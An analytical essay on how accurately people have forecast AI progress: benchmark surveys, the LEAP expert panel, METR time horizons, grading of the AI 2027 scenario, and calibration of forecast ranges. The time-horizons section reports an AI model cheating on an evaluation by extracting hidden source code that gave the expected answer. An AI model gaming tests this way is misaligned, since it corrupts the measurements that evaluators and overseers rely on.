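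Comparing the two groups of forecasters gives a rough test of the same idea, because the superforecasters' forecasts look much like the experts' forecasts shrunk somewhat toward the status quo. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did on both climate questions, and they gave less probability to the large advance that occurred on all four AI questions. Their extra caution made them more accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate about AI. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance.

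It is less clear why the errors ran in opposite directions. One reason may be that cheaper hydrogen and more captured carbon dioxide depend on building industrial plants, while a new language model can raise a benchmark score on the day of its release. Levermore saw a similar split between text and robotics in the 2016 survey. But there are only two climate questions here, and the forecasts for both could have been wrong for reasons specific to those industries.

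### People against simple algorithms

The institute also compared its participants with two simple algorithms, one that forecast no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual participants did not beat either one.

The algorithms did well partly because of the types of question asked. Many questions were about unlikely events, which then didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. The result wasn't due to a lack of skill among the participants. The institute had put some of the questions to a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would place the typical member of the public at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament.

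When there are few questions, a no-change forecast can look better than it is on unlikely events. Suppose a tournament asks about ten unrelated events, each with a true chance of 5%. A good forecaster assigns 5% to each, and an algorithm assigns 0%. The forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.0475 against 0.05. But there is a 60% chance that none of the ten events happens. In that case the algorithm gets a perfect score, so it would usually win despite having the worse forecasts. If one of the events were a nuclear war, basing policy on the algorithm's forecasts would also be dangerous.

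Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation over individual performance, enough to lift an average participant to about the 84th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. The institute found weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, and no evidence that it beat trend extrapolation. Replacing each forecast with the median shrinks it all the way to the centre of the group, so the size of the gain suggests that much of the difference between individuals was noise. But the superforecasters shared the error of expecting too little progress on MATH and MMLU, so their median was too low as well.

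These results are a good reason to shrink an individual's forecast toward the group median, and probably partway toward no change, for a mix of short-run questions about global risks. They can't be applied to AI alone, because the institute's summary gives the comparison for all the resolved questions together, and the AI benchmarks were neither unlikely events nor slow-moving quantities.

The no-change algorithm must have done badly on the three benchmarks, because even the participants, who predicted some progress, predicted too little. The best score on a benchmark can't fall, so no change is the lowest sensible forecast. Extending the trend would at least have predicted some improvement, but we can't tell from the pooled comparison whether it would have beaten the participants on AI.

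### Who the experts were

The experts gave the AI outcomes about two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. This may not show that knowledge of AI helped, because there were few AI experts. Hadshar reports that about 30 answered the questions about catastrophic risk from AI, and only five to nine answered those about when advanced AI would arrive. If similarly few answered the benchmark questions, a couple of people who expected unusually fast progress could have raised the experts' figures a lot.

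The experts were also an unusual group. In the discussion under the institute's 2023 announcement, one reader noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Another quoted the tournament's report, in which about 42% of experts and 9% of superforecasters said they had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long taken an interest in advanced AI. People who volunteer to spend months debating human extinction may have expected fast AI progress before they gained any expertise. Four related questions are too few to separate that explanation from real expertise. Across the tournament, forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk.

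Long-run answers were also very sensitive to wording. In a follow-up survey after the tournament, 23 AI experts gave their chances that world output would, in some year, exceed its previous high by more than 15%. Their median was 15% for a question that called this event "transformative AI" and set a deadline of 2070, but 5% for a question that mentioned only the growth and set a deadline of 2100. Anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so the second median should have been at least as high as the first. The superforecasters' median was also lower for the second question, but only slightly (3% versus 3.8%). Small differences between forecasts of this kind aren't worth much attention when a label can triple the probability.

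### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The timing explains some of the surprise but doesn't excuse it, because anyone forecasting benchmark scores for 2024 had to allow for systems that didn't exist yet. Expecting no large advances in two years was also a prediction that could be wrong.

The tournament's timing matters more for correcting today's forecasts, because the participants made their predictions before the public had seen a capable chatbot and have not revised them since. If forecasters have learned from the surprise and now expect faster progress, a correction large enough to fix the 2022 forecasts would be too large for their new ones.

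## Have forecasts made since late 2024 done better?

Forecasts made since late 2024 have done better on some benchmarks, but most still underestimated AI, and nearly all underestimated AI companies' revenue. The arrival of capable chatbots partly excuses the mistakes of 2022, but it doesn't excuse these, because the forecasters already knew about ChatGPT and GPT-4. The forecasts come from readers of an AI newsletter, a standing panel of experts, a scenario called AI 2027, and the leaders of AI companies. Each group came to forecasting in a different way, which affects how much we can learn from its record.

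### Newsletter readers forecast 2025

Around the start of 2025, AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked people where several measures would stand at the end of the year. Most of the 421 respondents came through its newsletter and its posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, 17 years earlier than the median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

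| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60, then 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real Python software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
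| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the code the AI starts with, and a score of 1 matches that of a human expert. Annualised revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

Some of the starting values were out of date almost immediately. OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to about 24% and the best score on SWE-bench Verified from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the reference figures in the survey several weeks after its release, and some respondents who forecast slow progress on SWE-bench still used 55% as the starting point in their explanations.

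The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the outcome partly because two opposite errors cancelled. The median was around 30% below the eventual score before o3 and around 10% too high after it. The new starting value was also a little high. It came from OpenAI's own tests, while the outcome came from Epoch AI's, in which o3 had scored at most 18.7%.

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which respondents' forecasts were clearly too high. The median forecast was 88%. Respondents argued, reasonably, that labs compete hard on this benchmark and that scores tend to rise quickly once they pass the middle of the range. But all the models that Epoch AI had run on it had together solved 87% of its problems at least once, so the median respondent expected one model to do about as well as all of them combined.

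Forecasts for Cybench were 20 points too low. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and found two likely causes. Many respondents said the benchmark looked hard but did not extrapolate from the recent trend in scores. Many also thought that labs would avoid publishing high scores, because a model that does well at hacking competitions would attract scrutiny.

Forecasts for the other two benchmarks are harder to score. The best OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI first wrote up the survey, and a later correction to 72.6% doubled the forecast error. The benchmark's maintainers had also changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so scores from the start and end of the year aren't fully comparable. The RE-Bench outcome comes from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks, and newer models might have done better. Some respondents forecast RE-Bench scores above 1.82, higher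 than the survey's notes implied was possible.

This is still a much better record than the 2022 tournament's. It could mean that people who follow AI closely forecast it well, or only that people who always expect fast progress did well in a fast year. The survey gives some evidence against the second explanation. Respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to make more aggressive benchmark forecasts but scored slightly worse, by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Results on the survey's questions about dangerous capabilities were more mixed.

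### A panel of experts

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the 2022 tournament, began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey of people it selects for their standing in their fields. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 277 experts, a broad group made up of 63 computer scientists, 57 people working in industry, 60 economists and 97 research staff at think tanks. The survey also went to 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

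These forecasters were more cautious than the newsletter readers, which made their benchmark forecasts much less accurate. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members, forecast that the best FrontierMath score would be 32% at the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The best score was already 40% at the end of 2025, and it reached 94% in September 2026. AI Digest's respondents had forecast 40% for the end of 2025 more than half a year before Todd made his forecast.

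The panel made a similar mistake about programming. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030 on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025, the institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had scored 33%, about five years early.

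That result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant five of them, as a reader pointed out under the institute's post. Before GPT-5.2, the best models had solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. One extra problem moves the score by almost seven points, and the best score among many models will be partly luck. Still, the experts' forecast for 2026 amounted to about two problems. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 at 53%, which would be eight problems on a set of that size.

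The panel also underestimated the use of AI at work, but by less. Most members expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, according to Todd, and the actual figure was 5.7%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project's white paper, reports that the median expert expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, roughly four times the level at the time. That puts the starting level at about 4.5%, so the panel's forecast for the end of 2025 implied almost no change.

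On mathematics, the panel did better than the conference authors, who had expected AI to solve a famous open problem around 2054. In the white paper, the median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about a year after LEAP asked the question. If the chance were the same every year, 60% by 2040 would imply only about a 6% chance in the first year. But a single early success is weak evidence of a forecasting error, and the median expert did think success by 2040 was more likely than not.

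Todd's comparison may make the panel look somewhat worse than it will turn out to be, because he wrote in October 2026, when the questions about the end of the year were still open. As with the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament, underestimates can be identified before the deadline, but overestimates can't. That bias can't explain a FrontierMath score of 94% where most of the panel had expected less than 32%, and it doesn't affect the question about AI at work, which had already come due.

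### Time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks an AI can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff estimate how long a human expert would take to complete each of more than a hundred software tasks. They then fit a curve that relates this time to an AI's chance of success. An AI's 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, and its 50% time horizon is the longer length at which the curve gives a 50% chance. Both refer to the time a human expert would take, not the time the AI spends working.

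LEAP asked about the 80% time horizon between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest on record was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecasts for the end of 2026 as 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The public's median was already too low, and the experts' was only 18 minutes above the new record, with more than seven months left in the year. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October he thought that forecast was on track.

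The experts were more cautious still on a related question, giving an even chance that the 80% time horizon would reach 8 hours by 2030. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, while reaching 8 hours by 2030 from there means doubling about every three years. The two medians may come from different people, but together they imply that progress would slow sharply as soon as the first question closed.

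Superforecasters expected 8 hours by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. In the 2022 tournament, they had predicted slower progress than experts on every AI question scored so far, and in December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute still found that experts tended to predict more progress when the two groups disagreed. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters also raised their estimates of AI's overall impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did. At least some superforecasters seem to have learned from their record.

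Individual forecasters with a strong record have struggled too. Ajeya Cotra, who placed third in the AI Digest survey, forecast in January 2026 that the longest 50% time horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, up from about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), written seven weeks later, she reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and that she thought her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

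It may be impossible to tell whether she was right about that, because the measure is reaching its limit. Few of METR's tasks are long enough to test the newest models, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. Cheating is a larger problem. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) put the model's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, and at more than 270 hours if it counts as success. A forecast of 24 hours could therefore be well above or well below the truth, depending on how cheating is scored. In November, METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), described these capabilities as getting harder to measure.

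### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2027. The scenario describes in detail how, during 2027, AI could take over coding, then take over AI research, and then reach superintelligence. It contains many numerical predictions, which the group has graded several times.

They express the result as a pace of progress, where 1 means that events are moving as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion in June 2025, about two months later. OpenAI reached that figure in October, after about six months, so its valuation rose at roughly a third of the scenario's pace.

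Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that rate, the takeoff that AI 2027 places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. Progress was slower than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, where the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best was 74.5%. AI Digest's respondents had made the same kind of error. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

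The overall figure depends heavily on the averaging method. The authors get 65% by grouping the predictions into categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, though Lifland and Kokotajlo consider this a worse indicator. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. The 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph they originally shared, which contained an error.

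Later grades were higher. The authors' preliminary analysis in July 2026 put the pace at 75%, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put it at 70% to 90% in August. Faster progress probably accounts for some of the increase, but the August grade also left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had been too fast. The August range therefore doesn't cover the same set of predictions as the February figure.

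The November update was more striking. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports two findings from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7, which would be five months ahead of AI 2027. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

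That estimate deserves some caution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The same general quantity, the boost AI gives to AI research, had been well behind the scenario in the February grading, partly because the authors had lowered their estimate of how large it was in early 2025. A measure that can go from well behind to five months ahead within a year is a poor basis for a precise grade, but it is better evidence that the authors' August forecasts were too slow.

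AI 2027 was also meant as a modal forecast, Todd notes, describing the most likely course of events rather than the median one. For AI milestones, the most likely date usually comes before the median, because a milestone can't arrive earlier than today but can be delayed by decades, and that long tail of delays pulls the median later. Suppose the wait for a milestone has a lognormal distribution with a median of five years and a standard deviation of 0.8 on the natural log scale. The most likely arrival time is then only about 2.6 years away, and the milestone has a 21% chance of arriving by then, so a scenario based on the most likely date would be too early about four times in five.

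The median forecast of Lifland, one of the scenario's main authors, supports the same point. The scenario has AI automating coding by early 2027, but he expected a superhuman coder in 2030. Those dates are about two and five years after April 2025, so his median implied progress at roughly 40% of the scenario's pace. By this estimate, the measured pace of 75% is slower than the scenario but faster than his median implied. The comparison is rough, because a late milestone is compatible with benchmarks that rise quickly at first.

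The authors have been revising those medians. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029 and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's by a similar amount, because agentic coding had improved faster than they expected. By November, all the authors thought it likely that AI would replace human AI researchers in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. None of these dates has arrived, so the revisions show only that the authors now think their earlier medians were too late.

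### Company leaders

Among the groups Todd compared, the leaders of AI companies were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and he thinks they were only slightly so. His rule of thumb is that what they said would happen in six months actually took six to 18. That is up to three times as long as predicted, which is a fairly large correction in proportional terms. By comparison, at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, the events of AI 2027 would take only 1.1 to 1.4 times as long as it allows.

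In December 2024, Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. That prediction missed. When 2026 began, the model with the longest measured time horizon succeeded only about half the time on software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. Todd's rule would turn Musk's one year into one to three years, so the adjusted forecast couldn't be judged wrong until the end of 2027.

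In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, people still wrote most of the world's new software. In October, Amodei said the prediction had come true at Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with. He could reasonably say so because he had not specified whose code he meant, but most listeners would have judged the prediction wrong.

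The clearest success was a forecast about mathematics, the subject where nearly everyone else most underestimated progress. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent results on open problems. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

Three examples are too few to establish a track record, and no complete list of leaders' predictions exists. The surveys asked everyone the same questions, but company leaders choose what to predict and how precisely. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, has predicted ten-person companies worth a billion dollars "pretty soon", which can't be judged late because it gives no date. Leaders also have investors and recruits to impress, and journalists are more likely to repeat a bold prediction than a dull one. Even with those incentives to exaggerate,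 Todd found their predictions closer to the truth than many people assumed.

### Revenue and public concern

Revenue is the one quantity that several of these groups forecast, and it beat all of the forecasts below.

| Forecaster | Revenue forecast (annualised) | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest respondents | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| AI 2027 | OpenAI, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
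| AI 2027 | Largest AI company, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |
| LEAP superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

AI Digest's respondents forecast too low partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. That figure, $4.7 billion, used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and by the end of that year OpenAI and Anthropic were already at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly two fifths of the shortfall. The rest came from expecting too little growth, since revenue grew to about 4.8 times its starting level over the year. Some respondents may have forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of the annualised figure, but of the 33 who explained their forecasts,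 only two clearly did so.

Todd predicted that the leading companies would reach $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026. In October he said this was the only one of his forecasts that might prove too optimistic.

Forecasts of public concern, by contrast, were too high. AI Digest's respondents expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, but it rose by about half. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead also found that the biggest error in AI 2027 was about public attention. They wonder whether they picked a bad measure, since AI seems much more prominent than a year earlier. They have a point, because someone can worry a lot about AI and still name prices or immigration as the country's main problem. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents picked a round number such as 1% or 2%.

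The direction of error therefore depends on the forecaster and the quantity. LEAP's members underestimated benchmark progress, revenue and, to a lesser extent, the use of AI at work. AI Digest's respondents were close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but they underestimated revenue and scores on Cybench and OSWorld, and overestimated public concern and scores on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 also overestimated public concern and SWE-bench Verified scores and underestimated revenue, while company leaders tended to promise things too early. Moving all of these forecasts toward the status quo would have improved the leaders' dates and the forecasts of public concern, but worsened LEAP's benchmark forecasts and almost every revenue forecast.

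## Were the stated ranges of uncertainty wide enough?

Most of the errors described so far are in medians. A wrong median does less harm if the forecaster also gave a wide range and the outcome fell inside it, but AI outcomes often fell outside the stated ranges. Forecasters' ranges for language benchmarks in 2021 were far too narrow, and so were many of those on Metaculus. Some later ranges did better, partly because they were wider and their central estimates were higher.

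### Uncertain, or just later?

The fact that AI is unpredictable doesn't imply that it will take longer than expected. Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a median wait of 10 years, and a critic replies that nobody can know this. The forecaster could respond by doubling the median or by keeping it and widening the distribution. In this example the waits are lognormal, with a standard deviation on the natural log scale of 0.8 in the first two rows and 1.6 in the third.

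| Forecast | Median wait | Chance within 5 years | Chance of more than 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 years | 19% | 4% |
| Later | 20 years | 4% | 19% |
| Wider | 10 years | 33% | 19% |

Both responses raise the chance of a very long wait to 19%. But moving the forecast later leaves almost no chance of an arrival within five years, while widening it makes one much more likely. A forecaster who doubled the median would also have to double the spread to keep the five-year chance at 19%.

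Some of the AI researchers' answers to the ESPAI look like the second row. The 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour, when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. According to Adamczewski, respondents who were given fixed dates put the median chance at 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50. Someone who thought the future of AI was very hard to foresee would not have put the ten-year chance at zero.

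The LEAP panel produced a much wider forecast in spring 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its members when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this before 2100. Assuming it happens by then, the median expert's central estimate was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. Quoting only "2050" leaves out the 20% chance of arrival by 2039. It also makes the forecast sound earlier than it is, because the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

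### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group commissioned forecasts of the best scores on four AI benchmarks in June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Between 60 and 70 people made forecasts on the platform Hypermind. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, or about $80 per person. Forecasters gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check whether the first year's results fell inside their 90% ranges.

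| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result | Inside the 90% range? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (contest mathematics) | 12.7% | 50.3% | no |
| MMLU (academic and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% | no |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% | yes |
| CIFAR-10, robust accuracy (recognising images altered to fool the AI) | 70.4% | 66.6% | yes |

If the ranges had been calibrated and the results independent, the chance of two or more misses out of four would have been about 5%. But as in the 2022 tournament, misses on MATH and MMLU are not fully independent.

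The MATH forecast was awkward because progress came in one jump. The best score was about 7% until Google's Minerva model reached 50.3%, a result Google published on the day the question was due to resolve. If Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. A range clustered around 12.7% fitted neither outcome well. The forecasters needed to leave some probability for a large jump, as had happened on LAMBADA, another language benchmark, where the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year of the benchmark's release.

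The ranges were too narrow partly because Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. One participant, commenting on *AI forecasting two years in*, recalled that this had severely constrained some forecasts. The same person suspected that showing the current score beside each question had pulled uninformed forecasters' estimates down. But the limit doesn't explain the miss on MATH. Another participant, Eli Lifland, later a main author of AI 2027, thought the result would very probably have been above his 95th percentile even without the limit. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. The score AI reached in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

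The Hypermind forecasts for later years did no better on MATH. The median for June 2025 was 52%, with a range of roughly 40% to 60%. The Metaculus question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* by 2025 (Barnett 2021) resolved at 94.8%, six months before Hypermind's deadline. Even a range three times as wide, with the same centre, would have reached only about 80%.

### Wider ranges in the second round

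In July 2022, after the first misses, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. His median forecast for MATH was 73%, with a 10% chance of a score below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. His range for one year ahead covered 35 points, compared with about 20 points in the Hypermind forecast for four years ahead.

He reached it in a one-hour exercise with his research group, using several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress unchanged gave 85%. Assuming that progress would slow to 60% of that rate, as it often had on other benchmarks after a large early gain, gave 71%. Counting how often labs released major language models suggested a 12% chance of little or no progress. He also allowed for having been too cautious before. His first median was 71%, and he raised it to 73% after seeing that Metaculus's was 74%.

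The results were 69.6% on MATH, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, at the 66th. Metaculus's forecasts were similar and did slightly better. Two results are too few to establish Steinhardt's claim that both sets of forecasts were well calibrated. If his 80% ranges contained the truth only half the time, there would still have been a one-in-four chance that both results fell inside them.

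Hypermind's forecasters had mixed results in their second round. On MATH they beat Steinhardt, because their range was narrower and still contained the result. On MMLU the result was far outside their range for the second year running. Their main mistake was expecting almost no progress. Their median was 72.5%, even though Steinhardt had calculated that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give 74.2%.

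Steinhardt found that the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave wider ranges for the 2024 scores than the AI experts did, measured from the median to the 95th percentile. Yet the experts' forecasts looked better by August 2023, because their medians were higher and the superforecasters' were too low. At that time, Metaculus gave a 30% chance that the 2024 MMLU score would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, and a 50% chance that it would exceed the superforecasters'. Both figures should have been close to 5%.

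Steinhardt's median forecast for MATH in 2024 was 80.7%, close to the experts' 80%, but his 95th percentile was 97.5% and theirs was 95%. Metaculus forecasters gave a 15% chance of a score above the experts' limit and a 7% chance of one above his. A gap of 2.5 points had this much effect because there is so little room left near the top of a benchmark. Steinhardt attributed the difference between his forecast and the experts' mainly to practice, since most novices underestimate how wide such a range has to be.

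### Metaculus's questions about AI

A wider set of AI questions, not limited to benchmarks, gives a different picture. In *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, Charles Dillon, a volunteer for Rethink Priorities, examined the Metaculus forecasts that had come due by mid-2021. Sixteen were numerical questions with a clear bearing on how fast or how safely AI was developing. About half of the results should have fallen between the forecasts' 25th and 75th percentiles. Only two did, and both were counts of research papers, which usually follow a steady trend. If the questions were independent, calibrated forecasters would do that badly about one time in 500.

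The errors were evenly split, with eight results faster or less safe than forecast and eight slower or safer. Some of the causes had little to do with AI research. Bitcoin mining pushed up the price of graphics chips, which made one forecast badly wrong. On other questions, nobody had tried to improve the score or submitted the result in the required form. Wider ranges would have covered errors like these, which no single shift of the medians would have corrected.

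Forecasters did better on Dillon's yes-or-no questions. Their Brier score on 41 of them was 0.2027, almost exactly the score expected if their probabilities were perfectly calibrated. But they expected about 17 of the events to happen, and only 11 did. So in 2021 there was weak evidence that this community overestimated AI progress, whereas forecasters underestimated it on MATH and MMLU.

A larger analysis by Metaculus in 2023 covered 64 yes-or-no and 88 numerical or date questions. On the numerical questions, with each range rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the community median had a continuous ranked probability score of 0.096, where lower is better. Spreading probability evenly over the whole range would have scored 0.172. The forecasts were therefore much better than ignorance, but this doesn't show that they were wide enough, because the score limits the penalty for a confident miss.

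The same analysis includes a direct test of stretching. Metaculus publishes a forecast that gives more weight to people with good records and then extremizes. On yes-or-no questions it scored better than the community median, 0.182 against 0.207. On numerical questions it scored slightly worse, 0.103 against 0.096. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, explained in the comments that the community was already overconfident on the numerical questions it did worst on, and that extremizing made this worse. The gap on numerical questions is small, and the method combines reweighting with extremizing, but the result suggests that a correction that improves probabilities can make ranges worse.

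In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), Javier Prieto looked at 69 resolved questions from a Metaculus contest with prize money. Overall, he found no evidence of bias, and the results were spread evenly enough across the forecast percentiles for the forecasts to pass as calibrated. The even spread came partly from opposite errors, since forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of relevant publications.

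Prieto also found that when forecasters expected too much, the result fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th. If the forecasts were calibrated, it would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th. This is in tension with his finding that the results were evenly spread, but with only 69 questions, a standard test can miss quite a large departure from an even spread. About 70% of the forecasts did better than spreading probability evenly. That may be better than it sounds, because, as Mühlbacher pointed out, even a perfect forecast of the sum of two dice would beat an even spread on only two throws out of three.

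### What a panel's median leaves out

A group's forecast contains two kinds of uncertainty. Each member is unsure, and the members also disagree with one another. If everyone's distribution counts equally, the two add up:

**total variance = average of the members' own variances + variance of the members' means**

Suppose two experts forecast the share of US work hours that AI will assist in 2030. One expects 10% and the other 26%, and each has a standard deviation of 8 points. Each expert's variance is 64, and the variance of their means is also 64. The pooled forecast is centred on 18% with a variance of 128, which is a standard deviation of 11.3 points. Quoting only 18% leaves out both the experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Adding one expert's margin of 8 points still leaves out the disagreement, which is half of the variance.

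*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports almost exactly this split. Across all the questions on which members could express a range, 49% of the total variation came from uncertainty within individual forecasters and 51% from disagreement between them. If one question had the same split, a typical expert's own standard deviation would be about 70% of the pooled one, so an outsider who took that expert's range as the field's would have a range about 30% too narrow.

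Experts' forecasts can differ widely. A quarter of the experts gave a chance above 81% that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and another quarter gave a chance below 30%. The reported median of 60% is far from both groups' forecasts. Similarly, a quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the sales revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expected less than 10%.

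Sometimes the disagreement among experts contains information that the median discards. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, but 23% of the experts had medians of at least 90%, a level AI passed in 2026. Pooling everyone's distributions would only partly solve this. If all the experts share a mistake, it won't show up in their individual ranges or in their disagreement, so the pooled range will also be too narrow.

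People may also leave out the disagreement because they don't know it exists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that 44% of those asked in the 2023 ESPAI thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, and only 10% thought they disagreed a lot. Yet when asked how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance of its arrival, the middle 70% of their answers ranged from 7 to 50 years.

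### Did nine months of surprises widen anyone's view?

LEAP asked its members in the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, to give probabilities for how important AI would be by 2040 on the forecaster Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity; and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

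The surprises of those months raised the forecasts somewhat but did not visibly widen them. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The experts also agreed more with each other, as the share whose most likely level was a technology of the century rose from 38% to 53%.

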